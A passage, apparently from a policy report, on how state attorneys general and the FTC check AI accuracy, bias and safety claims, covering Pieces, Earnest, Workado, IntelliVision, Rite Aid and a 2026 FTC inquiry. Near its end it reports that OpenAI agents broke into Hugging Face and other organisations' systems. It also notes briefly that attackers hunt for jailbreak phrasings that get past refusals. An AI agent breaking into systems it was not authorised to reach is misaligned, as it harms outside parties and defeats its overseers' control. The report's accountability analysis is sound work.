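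The size of the possible penalty partly explains the settlements. Texas's biometric law allows up to $25,000 per violation. If a court counted each of a million Texans as one violation, Meta could have owed $25 billion, so paying $1.4 billion to avoid a trial may have looked reasonable. The two sides would not have needed to agree on how the software worked. Google's case supports this explanation, since the company paid Texas a record sum even after winning in lower courts.

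The best reply is that evidence also creates bargaining power. Arizona had taken sworn testimony, hired five experts, survived most of Google's motion and come within three weeks of trial. Google had good reason to fear how a jury would react to its engineers' emails. But Arizona also gave up any changes to Google's conduct, possibly in exchange for more money, so the size of its settlement cannot show how much the evidence was worth.

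The court file is better evidence of what the office could do. Arizona's lawyers asked precise questions about when Google had stored exact coordinates and where it had told users about this, and they found experts who could explain the answers. That shows skill at checking records, even if much of it belonged to the outside firms and experts. The file is weaker evidence of whether the office could judge a disputed test, because no court ruled on whether Schmidt's study or Steckel's survey was sound.

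California would have much less leverage in a case under SB 53, because a court might treat a misleading system card as a single violation, with a penalty of at most $1 million, however many people use the model. The state could seek more under its Unfair Competition Law, which allows up to $2,500 per violation, but it would have to persuade a court to count violations by customer. If it failed, the developer could afford to lose, and the attorney general would need evidence strong enough to make the company want to avoid a trial regardless of the penalty.

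## Accuracy and bias cases: Pieces Technologies and Earnest

A claim about how often an AI model makes mistakes is harder to check than a claim about whether Google stored a user's location, because someone has to decide what counts as a mistake and then inspect enough of the model's output. Texas challenged such a claim by Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarised hospital patients' records, and settled in September 2024. In July 2025, Massachusetts settled with Earnest, a student lender, over a model that allegedly disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Both cases concerned how a model behaves over thousands of decisions, so they resemble a dispute about a safety test more than the privacy suits did.

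### What Pieces advertised

Pieces' software drafts summaries of a patient's condition and treatment from the hospital's electronic records. A hallucination in such a summary is a statement the record doesn't support, such as a diagnosis the patient never had. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000 and a "critical" rate under 0.001% (the same figure as a percentage), according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

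A year earlier, in an August 2023 press release, Pieces Technologies (2023) put its severe hallucination rate at "less than 0.1%", or 1 in 1,000. A summary line at the top of the release gave the rate as "<.001", which is the same figure as a fraction. The later claim was 100 times lower, which is the result of adding a percent sign to that fraction. The software may have improved that much, since the chief executive said the error rate was falling rapidly, or someone may have confused the units. An investigator could find out by asking for the calculation behind each number.

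### What counts as a severe hallucination

The rate is the number of severe hallucinations divided by the number of outputs checked, and a company has to make choices about both. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) shows how much the definition of a hallucination can matter. An automated judge checked notes that a model had written from 100 doctor-patient conversations. Under strict instructions, the judge found a hallucination rate of 35.2%. When the instructions allowed reasonable inferences and synonyms, the rate fell to 9.1%, close to the human reviewers' 10.4%. Under the strict instructions, for example, the judge had flagged "postprandial pain" where the patient had said "pain after I eat".

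Other kinds of error may not count at all. When physicians reviewed 100 AI-written summaries in a study reported by Stanford University (2026), they found hallucinations in 2%, inaccuracies in 20% and omissions in 25%. Severity is also a matter of judgement. One physician thought a summary was likely to cause moderate harm because it omitted that the patient had already completed a nine-day course of antibiotics, but independent reviewers decided it posed no risk.

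Pieces used its own severity scale and argued that the industry had no common one, according to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024). Pieces had a point, since almost two years later Bednarczyk and colleagues (2026) wrote that structured methods for assessing the safety risks of AI-written clinical summaries were still limited. They adapted a method from engineering that scores each type of failure by how often it occurs, how severe it is and how easily someone would notice it. Abridge, which sells software that drafts notes from medical conversations, has its own definitions of an unsupported claim and of "major" severity. Two companies could therefore advertise the same rate but be measuring different things.

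The error rate also depends on the unit counted. If a summary contains 20 statements, one severe error per 100,000 statements is one per 5,000 summaries.

### How many summaries someone has to check

Suppose the true rate is exactly one severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries. The chance that any one summary has none is 0.99999, so the chance that *n* randomly chosen summaries all have none is 0.99999 multiplied by itself *n* times. To say with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower than this, a tester who finds no errors must have checked enough summaries to bring that chance down to 5%:

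0.99999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99999) ≈ 299,600

Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, the sample needed to support a claimed error rate is about three divided by that rate, if the sample contains no errors. Even a few errors make the required sample considerably larger.

| Severe hallucinations found | Summaries needed to support "less than 1 per 100,000" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
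| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |
| 3 | 775,000 |

Pieces had enough summaries, more than 5.4 million by September 2024, but checking them was difficult. In a pilot study covered by Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern*, a trained clinician took an average of 92 minutes to label the errors in one summary. At that pace, checking 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or about 256 years of full-time work. Checking only for severe errors would be faster, but even at five minutes a summary it would take 14 years. Supporting the rate Pieces claimed in 2023, less than 1 in 1,000, would take only 3,000 summaries with no errors.

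A company can use software for the checking, but its claim then depends on how good that software is. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an automated checker flagged 606 items in AI-written medical answers. Only 284 were true hallucinations, and 235 were the checker's own mistakes. Such false alarms waste reviewers' time, but a checker can also miss errors, which undermines the company's claim. If it misses half of all severe hallucinations, the company would have to check 600,000 summaries without finding any to support the advertised rate.

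The calculation also assumes that errors occur independently. By August 2023 Pieces had written about 14 summaries per patient, and a mistake in one may carry over to the next, so 300,000 such summaries can provide much less evidence than 300,000 from different patients. A substantial change to the model can also make earlier results a poor guide to the new version.

### How Texas could have disproved the claim

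Disproving such a claim takes far less work than supporting it. If the advertised rate were true, 5,000 randomly chosen summaries would have less than a 5% chance of containing any severe hallucinations, so finding one would be good evidence against the claim. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the sample would almost certainly contain at least one. But if it were 1 in 20,000, five times the advertised rate, the sample would contain one or more only about 22% of the time.

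The office might have been able to test the claim without sampling any summaries. At the advertised rate, 5.4 million summaries should contain no more than about 54 severe hallucinations, so hundreds of confirmed reports from hospitals would contradict the claim. Pieces had said in 2023 that it guaranteed its low rate by contract, and such a contract would normally define the errors it covers. Investigators could have asked for the contracts and any claims hospitals had made under them. A short list of complaints would prove little, because a busy doctor can overlook a false statement.

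### What Texas obtained

The Texas Attorney General's Office said in *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) that Pieces had made false and misleading statements about the accuracy and safety of its products before deploying them at Texas hospitals. The office concluded that the metrics Pieces advertised were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived the hospitals. Pieces denied breaking the law or misstating its hallucination rate.

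The office does not appear to have published its own estimate of the software's error rate or described any test of the software. It could have concluded "likely inaccurate" by asking for the company's evidence and finding too little of it, which can be enough under the substantiation rule, or by finding contradictory internal records. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2024) indicates that leaders of the state's new privacy team worked on the matter. Neither approach would have required them to judge a medical summary.

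Pieces settled through an assurance of voluntary compliance, in which it agreed to disclose more clearly how it describes its products' performance and to tell hospitals and staff how to use the products and what harm they could cause. It paid no penalty, although Texas law allowed up to $10,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review. The assurance lasts five years, but Pieces could ask the office to rescind it after one year. As is typical of such agreements, a later breach is prima facie evidence of a violation under *Tex. Bus. and Com. Code Section 17.58* (Public.Law).

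Pieces complained that the state's press release misrepresented the agreement. According to the company, the agreement dealt only with how it reported hallucination rates and did not mention safety. If that is right, the office claimed more in the press release than the agreement contained. Even so, disclosure was a sensible remedy, because hospitals employ doctors who can decide whether a company's definition of "severe" matches their own. But the public still doesn't know whether the true rate was closer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

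### How Earnest's model scored applicants

Earnest refinances student loans, and from 2015 it used a scoring model to help decide whom to approve and at what interest rate. According to *In the matter of Earnest Operations LLC*, from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, staff chose the variables and weights they thought would predict default. Until September 13, 2017, one variable was the cohort default rate of the applicant's school, which is the share of its former students who default on federal loans within a set period. The model turned this rate into a subscore and added it to the total. Two people with identical incomes and debts could therefore get different scores because their schools had different default rates.

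The state alleged that this had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants. A rule has a disparate impact when it burdens one racial group more than others, even though it never mentions race. The enforcer doesn't have to show intent to discriminate. Under the usual legal test, the enforcer first identifies the practice and measures the disparity. The lender can then show that the practice serves a legitimate business need. The enforcer can still win by showing that a less discriminatory method would meet that need.

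### Calculating disparate impact

Suppose that 10,000 people apply to a lender that automatically rejects graduates of schools with high default rates.

| | Black applicants | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Rejected under the school rule | 180 | 450 |
| Rejection rate | 18% | 5% |

The rule rejects 18% of Black applicants and 5% of all others, a relative risk of 3.6. Black applicants make up 10% of all applicants but 28.6% of those rejected, a disparity ratio of 2.86. An analyst then tests whether chance could explain the difference. If race and rejection were unrelated, about 63 of the 630 rejected applicants would be Black, and chance would rarely push that number above 80, but 180 of those rejected are Black.

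These invented figures are close to those in a federal case about the same variable. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. SouthEast Bank* (2025) alleges that a Tennessee bank automatically refused to refinance student loans for graduates of schools whose default rate was above the national average. Under the cut-off in force from September 2018 to February 2020, Black graduates made up 9.42% of bachelor's degree recipients from otherwise eligible schools but 28.16% of those excluded. The disparity ratio (the second figure divided by the first) was 2.99 and the relative risk was 3.77, both statistically significant at the 1% level. The government calculated these figures from public education statistics, without data on applicants' race.

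Testing Earnest's model requires another step, because the default rate affected only part of the score. An analyst would rerun past applications without that part and see how many decisions and interest rates changed in each group. The analyst would also have to estimate each applicant's race, since lenders generally may not ask about it for such loans. The settlement alleges a disparity but gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how large it was or who calculated it.

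Regulators had raised concerns about this use of default rates years before. According to the SouthEast complaint, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer lending, warned in 2012 that it could harm minority students. The CFPB found that Black and Hispanic students were almost twice as likely as students in general to attend schools above default-rate cut-offs of 8% and 12%. *This Was Always the Plan but Regulators Shouldn’t Accept It* (Piece, 2026) reports that in 2014 a federal banking regulator ordered the lender Sallie Mae to stop using the rates to target its private student lending. An investigator who found the variable in Earnest's model could therefore look up why it was a problem.

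### What Massachusetts found in the files

*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) credits two lawyers, a paralegal and an investigator with the case and names no technical expert. Such a team could handle most of the allegations. Until 2018, Earnest's staff could override the model without written rules for exceptions, and internal chats showed them discussing one another's biases. Until June 2023, a separate rule automatically rejected applicants without at least a green card. When staff rejected someone for a reason that wasn't in a drop-down menu, they picked another reason, so some applicants received false explanations.

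The state also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact, and treated that failure as part of an unfair or deceptive practice. Earnest's policy required its compliance officer to receive written certification that each new lending criterion met its fair-lending rules, but the officer never received one. An enforcer can prove this by requesting the certificates, without statistical analysis.

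Earnest denied the allegations, paid $2.5 million and agreed to stop using default rates and school rankings. It must now test its lending models and automatic rejection rules every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must also keep an inventory of each model's algorithms, training and test data, parameters, dates of use and test results. After filing a first compliance report, it must report annually for three years.

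The office can also request raw data on Massachusetts consumers, so it can calculate the disparities itself. That is stronger verification than the states obtained from Google. However, the agreement doesn't specify a statistical method or the largest acceptable disparity, and it came nearly eight years after Earnest dropped the default-rate subscore.

### Why bias was easier to prove than accuracy

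Rejected loan applications are easy to count, so once both sides have the data, they can calculate the same relative risk and argue about what caused it. Texas and Pieces did not agree even on what they were counting. Lenders also had decades of notice, because the federal credit regulation had recognised disparate impact since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Texas had only a general ban on deception, which did not specify how to measure a hallucination.

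The different outcomes don't prove that Massachusetts obtained a payment because it had better statistics. Earnest also faced allegations that required no statistics, about false rejection notices and its immigration rule. The payment was small for a lender, and no court tested either state's evidence.

The legal standard for bias has since become less secure. In April 2026 the CFPB published a rule, due to take effect on July 21, that removes disparate impact from the federal credit regulation, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). Massachusetts based part of its case on federal credit law, and that part would be harder to repeat. But it also alleged a direct breach of its own consumer-protection law, and the federal rule does not affect state disparate-impact laws (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026). States can still calculate disparities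 the same way, but they now have to rely more on their own statutes to treat those disparities as illegal.

### Claims about cyberattacks

The sample-size calculation applies directly to a claim that a model refuses requests for help with cyberattacks. If a developer sends 3,000 randomly chosen requests and the model refuses them all, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the model complies with fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests of that kind. This is much weaker evidence of safety than the equivalent figure for a hospital summary, because attackers search for the wording most likely to make the model fail. A single phrasing that gets past the safeguards can be copied and used thousands of times, so a low average failure rate may offer little protection.

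Claims about what a model can do usually rest on far too few tests for this kind of statistics. The same formula produced the 28% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol's nine failed challenges. More attempts would narrow that range, but only for challenges of the same type. No law or accepted method determines which challenges to use, whereas fair-lending analysts can start from a lender's actual applicants.

An absolute claim is easier to challenge. If a developer said its model could not help with a cyberattack, one reproducible attack using the model would disprove it, and an attorney general could get the demonstration from an outside researcher. Developers usually make narrower claims, such as OpenAI's that it was treating a model as below its Critical threshold. A successful attack on one weak system would not contradict that claim.

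The kind of disclosure Texas obtained would also add little to a system card that already explains its tests. The missing certificates at Earnest are a more useful precedent. A safety framework may require a named group to approve a rating before release, or require a test after each major update. An attorney general can ask for the signed approval or the dated results, and a large developer that promised these records but cannot produce them is exposed to enforcement under SB 53 even if its model is safe.

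## The Federal Trade Commission's cases on AI accuracy claims

The FTC has brought several cases like the one Texas brought against Pieces. Since 2023 it has had an office of technologists who work alongside its lawyers, and few states have anything comparable. Its cases are therefore a fair test of what in-house technical expertise adds.

### The Office of Technology

The FTC set up its Office of Technology in February 2023 under then-chair Lina Khan. By 2024 the agency had roughly 1,300 people, and the office had about a dozen technologists, including software engineers, data scientists and specialists in security and design.

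Lawyers still run the cases, but technologists help them write investigative subpoenas that name the right datasets, logs and model versions. Technologists also read what the company sends back, suggest questions for its engineers, and help find outside experts and draft orders that the company can carry out. Their help matters most at the start of a case. Asking for the number of different people in a face dataset produces one useful figure, whereas asking for "all documents about training data" may produce thousands of pages of slides.

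The FTC's complaints don't credit individual staff, so it is hard to tell how much the technologists contributed to any one case. After becoming chairman in January 2025, Andrew Ferguson appointed a new chief technology officer, Jake Denton. The office's size in late 2026 is unclear.

### Workado's 98% claim

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool that estimated whether a person or an AI model had written a text. It advertised the tool as 98.3% accurate and trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. In its complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the FTC alleges that Workado had neither built nor trained the model behind the tool. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online. They had trained it only to tell human-written research abstracts from ones written by ChatGPT.

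The students tested the model on academic text, non-academic text and a mixture of the two, and published the results. Workado advertised the academic score. On non-academic text, the model's best overall accuracy was 74.5%, and it detected only 53.2% of AI-written passages. Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy, but the company never tested the tool on that kind of writing.

The FTC relied on the students' results and cited no test of its own. Once investigators knew which model Workado used, they could find the relevant figures on a public web page. The FTC's notice inviting public comment on the settlement, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), lists two attorneys from the Northwest regional office as contacts.

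The FTC then misdescribed the result as the tool's accuracy. The model caught 53.2% of the AI-written text, but accuracy also counts the human-written text it labelled correctly. The agency's press release said that "independent testing" had put the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content at 53%. The head of its consumer protection bureau said the product did no better than a coin toss, as CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities* reports.

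Suppose the students had used 1,000 non-academic texts, half of them written by people, and that both figures came from this one test. The model would have correctly identified 266 of the 500 AI texts. To label 745 texts correctly overall, it must also have correctly identified 479 of the 500 human texts. It would have mislabelled the other 21 as AI-written, compared with about 250 for a coin toss. The people who ran the test had also made the model, so the testing was less independent than it appeared from the press release.

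None of this helped Workado, because 74.5% is also far below 98.3%. The complaint itself is more precise, comparing the tool to a coin toss only for customers checking whether their AI-written copy would be detected. But a frontier developer's lawyers would exploit such a mistake. The agency that made it has its own technologists, but they can only catch mistakes in documents they get to review.

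### IntelliVision's four claims

IntelliVision sold face-recognition software for home security systems. It claimed that the software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, had been trained on millions of faces, showed no gender or racial bias, and could not be fooled by a photograph. The FTC needed different evidence for each claim.

The FTC checked IntelliVision's accuracy claim against a test run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which compares face-recognition algorithms from many companies. Ferguson (2024) points out in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that IntelliVision's software was not among the hundred best that NIST had tested. To check the claim about training data, the FTC needed only to look at records. According to its complaint, IntelliVision had used images of about 100,000 people and then generated variants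 of them.

IntelliVision had no tests to support its claim of zero bias. Mondaq's *Face Value* adds that the software's error rates differed between demographic groups. The company had tested whether a photograph could fool the software, but the FTC considered those tests insufficient for such an unqualified claim. The tests also did not compare results across demographic groups.

That last allegation came closest to a test-validity check, and IntelliVision's wording made the check easier. A company that says its software "cannot" be fooled needs very strong evidence, so the FTC did not have to decide how much testing would support a more modest claim.

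The FTC also avoided an argument over test design, because NIST had published its ranking for other purposes. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models but relies on voluntary agreements with developers. An enforcer may therefore find that no government body has tested the claim it wants to challenge.

### Evolv, DoNotPay and Rite Aid

Evolv sold AI-assisted weapons scanners to schools and advertised that they detected weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. The FTC sued in November 2024, alleging that the scanners had missed weapons and set off alarms over laptops and binders. In October 2022, a student got a seven-inch knife past one of the scanners and stabbed another student with it. The FTC relied mainly on what had happened in schools and doesn't appear to have tested a scanner itself. One missed knife disproves a claim that a scanner catches every weapon,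 but it is little evidence of how often the scanner fails.

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC's September 2024 complaint, the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and had no lawyers on staff to check its work. The FTC did not have to show that the chatbot gave bad advice.

The Rite Aid case was about conduct rather than advertising. From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain used face recognition in hundreds of stores to identify people it suspected of shoplifting. In December 2023 the FTC alleged that this was an unfair practice, because Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it or tracked its false alarms. Staff followed and searched innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl. The strongest evidence was that in five days the system reported more than 900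 matches for a single image, at over 130 stores across the country. One person could not have visited all those stores in that time, so the errors were clear even without an understanding of face recognition.

| Company | Claim or conduct | Whose evidence the FTC used |
|---|---|---|
| Workado | 98% accurate at detecting AI text | The student developers' published tests; Workado had none for its customers' kind of text |
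| IntelliVision | Among the most accurate, trained on millions of faces, no bias, cannot be fooled | NIST's ranking and the size of the training set; company tests were missing or insufficient |
| Evolv | Detects weapons and ignores harmless items | Incidents in schools |
| DoNotPay | Performs like a human lawyer | None needed, because the company had no tests |
| Rite Aid | Used face recognition without testing it | The system's alerts and the lack of prior tests |

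### Why missing evidence is the cheapest case

Under the substantiation rule, the FTC can prove a violation with a company's reply that it has no evidence for its claim. The FTC doesn't need to buy the product, design a test, hire an expert or establish how well the product works.

Even an easy test takes more work than asking for the company's own evidence. If Workado's tool had been 98.3% accurate, it would have made about two mistakes in 100 randomly chosen texts. At 74.5%, it would have made about 25. A technologist could easily distinguish these rates with a sample of 100, which would take an afternoon to check. But Workado could then have argued that the sample did not represent its customers' writing, or that the FTC had tested a later version of the tool. Asking for the company's evidence avoids both arguments. It saves much more work when the claim is about very rare errors, such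 as the rate Pieces advertised.

Frontier developers are less exposed to this kind of case because they do run tests and publish many of the results. The Workado case is the more useful precedent for them. Workado had evidence for one kind of text but made a claim about all kinds. A lawyer who reads a system card carefully can find the same gap, for instance if a company tests a model only in English but claims that it refuses dangerous requests in every language. Deciding whether the gap matters takes a specialist who knows whether safeguards that work in English usually work in other languages too.

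Where a developer has relevant tests, the FTC must show that they were not good enough. The order against Workado requires evidence that meets standards "generally accepted in the relevant fields", as quoted by CyberScoop. No such standards exist yet for many frontier evaluations. The law firm Crowell & Moring makes a similar point about AI products in general in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), but expects that companies will have to show how they trained and tested the model. A developer could reasonably object that it did not know what would count as enough evidence.

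Under the FTC's 1983 policy on deception, a statement with two reasonable meanings can be deceptive if one of them is false. This rule would help an enforcer in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI said its wording had been ambiguous. But the policy concerns how the intended audience would read a statement, and the audience for a safety framework may be more expert than the buyers of an AI-text detector.

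### What the orders require

The FTC's order bars Workado from making claims about how well its AI detectors work without competent and reliable evidence. The company must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and file a compliance report after one year and in each of the next three years, according to the FTC. The proposed order also required Workado to describe its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim, create certain records for ten years, and give the agency information on request. Most of its terms would last 20 years (FTC).

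These terms let the FTC ask its original question again with little effort. They don't provide for an inspector to test the product, so the agency has to notice a suspicious claim or a weak report, ask for the evidence and judge it. Companies comply mainly because breaking an order risks civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The FTC usually cannot seek penalties for a first deceptive claim of this kind, whereas many states can under their own laws.

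The payments in these cases have been small. DoNotPay paid $193,000, Workado's settlement included no payment, and Evolv's main concession was to let some schools cancel their contracts. For a company the size of OpenAI, restrictions on how it tests or releases models would matter far more than payments of this size.

Rite Aid accepted much stricter terms. The order banned it for five years from using face recognition for security. After that, it could use such a system only if it tested the system's accuracy before deployment and every year after, under conditions like those in its stores. It would also have to stop using the system if it could not control the risks. The testing requirement is close to a legal duty to run evaluations, which neither SB 53 nor the usual deception settlement imposes. It was never really put into practice, however, because Rite Aid closed its last stores in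 October 2025.

Rite Aid also had to delete the photographs it had collected and any models or algorithms developed from them. The FTC had used this remedy before, for example in 2021, when it required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models trained on users' photographs without proper consent. If Everalbum had deleted only the photographs, it would have kept most of what it had gained from them.

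To comply with such an order, a company traces which models used the data, deletes those models and the data, and confirms this in writing. The FTC can demand records but can rarely verify independently that no copy remains. Checking would require someone who can read training logs and storage records, so technologists are probably more useful for this than for proving that an advertisement lacked evidence.

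Deletion could be a serious threat to a frontier developer, since replacing a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But the remedy suits cases in which a company obtained its training data wrongly. A false statement about a safety test doesn't mean the data was wrongly obtained, so a court would have much less reason to order the model's destruction. If thousands of people have already downloaded the model's weights, deletion by the developer also wouldn't remove their copies.

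### How a change of control undid the Rytr order

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could generate customer reviews. A user typed a few words, and the tool added product details the user had not supplied. The FTC alleged in September 2024 that some subscribers had produced hundreds or even tens of thousands of reviews, and that Rytr had given them the means to deceive consumers. The company agreed to stop offering the feature.

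The commission's three Democrats voted for the case over the objections of its two Republicans, Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, who said that the tool had legitimate uses and that the FTC had not shown anyone had posted the reviews. In July 2025 the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, told the agency to review past orders that might burden AI innovation. Ferguson was chairman by then, and in December 2025 the commission set the Rytr order aside, about a year after it became final.

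Cases about accuracy claims fared better. The Workado investigation began under Khan, and Ferguson's commission voted 3–0 to approve the final order. As a commissioner, Ferguson had also supported the case against IntelliVision. The Mondaq article *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* describes the Workado case as one of a series of actions over AI marketing, including an August 2025 case against Air AI.

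The two groups of cases relied on different legal theories. Both political parties accept that a company should have evidence for what it tells customers, but they disagree about holding a company responsible for what customers might do with its product. An enforcer is therefore less likely to face political opposition for accusing a developer of misreporting a test than for arguing that its model is too easy to misuse.

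Even so, a single election changed which theories the FTC would pursue and led it to cancel an order it had already won. State enforcement is harder to reverse all at once because dozens of attorneys general answer to different voters. If one drops a case, the others can continue.

### The 2026 inquiry into frontier developers

The FTC's largest AI investigation began in summer 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). An agency official confirmed it to Capelouto and Gold on September 30, in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026). Ferguson was already worried about the companies when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but the attack made the matter more urgent, the official said in the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. The inquiry covers the whole industry, and also METR, which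 Anthropic and OpenAI had used to investigate incidents involving their agents.

On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic investigative subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long, for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On October 26 it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies had received similar demands, but a spokesperson did not name them (Curi 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

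These requests suit a records check, and neither of Curi's reports mentions a request to test a model. If the FTC wants to challenge an evaluation's validity, METR could be a useful source, since it knows how such tests work and holds some records outside the companies' control. But evaluators may become more reluctant to examine incidents if the work exposes them to subpoenas.

Developers could face charges other than deception. According to the Milwaukee Sun, Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that result in hacks. This theory differs from the one he rejected in Rytr, where customers would have caused any harm. The Rite Aid case offers some support for his suggestion, because it concerned people harmed by an untested system they had never chosen to use.

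An unfairness case would still have to show substantial injury to consumers. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI said it had notified 100 outside organisations about its models' misaligned activity. A break-in at one of them may have cost the organisation money without injuring any consumer. The FTC has often sued companies for failing to protect customer data they held, but here the developer's agents broke into other organisations' systems.

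Politics may also complicate the case. Ferguson leads the agency that must decide whether to sue, and he co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a group President Trump created to deal with advanced AI. Anthropic warned investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny, and the demands for testimony went out on the day it was pitching its share offering to them. Curi says the focus on Anthropic appears to support that warning. The evidence is thin, since OpenAI had received an equally long demand for documents and the FTC said it would contact more organisations. Anthropic could still raise the issue if it fought a subpoena.

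By early December 2026, the FTC had announced no lawsuit or settlement from the inquiry, and an earlier investigation of OpenAI gives little reason to expect one soon. In 2023 the agency demanded OpenAI's public statements about its products' capabilities, accuracy and risks, and any research on what consumers understood, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*. More than three years later, the agency has not announced a result. In September 2025 it also ordered OpenAI and six other chatbot makers to explain how they measured, tested and monitored their products' effects on children (Bloomberg Government's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025)). Those orders were for a study, not an enforcement case, but they gave the agency practice in asking developers about their tests.

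## Suits over harm to users: New Mexico against Meta, Florida against OpenAI

Most of the cases so far ended in settlements, so no jury weighed the evidence. New Mexico's suit against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, went to trial. In March 2026, after nearly seven weeks, a Santa Fe jury found that the company had broken the state's consumer-protection law. Florida sued OpenAI that June, alleging among other things that the company rushed safety testing. New Mexico's lawyers could use Meta's internal research at trial, whereas Florida built its complaint almost entirely from public material.

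### Accounts posing as children

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. The state alleged that Meta told the public its platforms were safe for children despite repeated warnings from its employees. It also called the platforms a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right everyone shares, such as public health. Section 230, a federal law, shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so the state sued over Meta's own statements and design choices, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026).

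The investigation relied on test accounts, in which an investigator poses as a child and records what the platform recommends, who makes contact and how the company responds. One account for a supposed 13-year-old girl gained more than 6,700 followers, most of them adult men, as Techyes (2023) reported from the complaint. Other test accounts received sexually explicit images and posts though they had shown no interest in them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial*. A later undercover operation led to criminal charges against three men, Fortune (2024) reported.

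Investigators can use decoy accounts to test a company's safety claims without access to its code. In 2023, a former Meta safety investigator posed as a 14-year-old girl to test the company's assurance that it keeps adults from contacting teenagers they aren't connected to. The results became evidence in New Mexico's case against Meta, according to the investigator's podcast, Community Standards' *Lowest Hanging Fruit*. But a few decoys cannot show how often real children encounter predators.

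Meta called the investigation "ethically compromised". Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, said that the state had used photographs of real children without consent and had worked through "aged" accounts, which are often hacked and resold, according to *New Mexico goes to trial to accuse Meta of facilitating child predators*. Using aged accounts is also a technical weakness, because their earlier activity may affect what the algorithm recommends. In court, Meta argued that the state had "cherry-picked" its evidence. Judge Bryan Biedscheid refused to exclude the undercover work, according to Daily Citizen's *New Mexico Accuses Meta of Egregious Harm to Children in Court Case*, so the jurors could weigh these objections. An office that expects the cherry-picking argument should log every account it opens, including those that nobody contacted.

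### What Meta's own research showed

Meta's files showed what the company knew about strangers' ability to reach children, which the decoys had demonstrated. An internal document from June 2019 reported that "26% of the people we recommend to Groomers were Teens", according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). In October 2020, an employee wrote that the "People You May Know" feature accounted for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules. A 2022 presentation found that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviour associated with problematic use.

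Judging how strongly Instagram's algorithm steered groomers towards teenagers would require comparing the 26% with how often it recommended teenagers to other adults. A deception case doesn't require that comparison, because the state could put the figure beside Meta's public assurances and ask why parents had not heard about it.

Meta argued in its defence that it had told the public about the risks. It publishes reports on the "prevalence" of content that breaks its rules, but Biedscheid found them inadequate. They were hard to find, with no direct link from the company's home page. They also measured what Meta could detect rather than what users experienced, as Nathaniel Lubin, one of the state's experts, testified.

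A system card could have both faults if the developer counted only the failures its own software caught and put an important caveat deep in the document.

### The experts on each side

The state divided the technical questions among specialists. Damon McCoy, an expert in social media safety systems, testified that Meta's own staff had considered features such as endless scrolling "addictive-like". Arvind Narayanan, an expert in social media algorithms, explained that Meta's software predicts what each user is most likely to engage with and ranks posts accordingly. Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist, testified about addiction. MLex's *Older jurors learn about social media tools during New Mexico Meta trial* reports that the jury was older and needed a crash course in how social media works.

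The judge heard the main dispute about causation without a jury in May 2026. Zachary Ward, an expert in health science and statistical modelling, had analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico students. He estimated that 21% of the state's 11- to 17-year-olds with at least one mental health concern would not have had it without social media. Epidemiologists call this share the attributable fraction. A standard formula for it is:

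attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) ÷ (1 + p(RR − 1))

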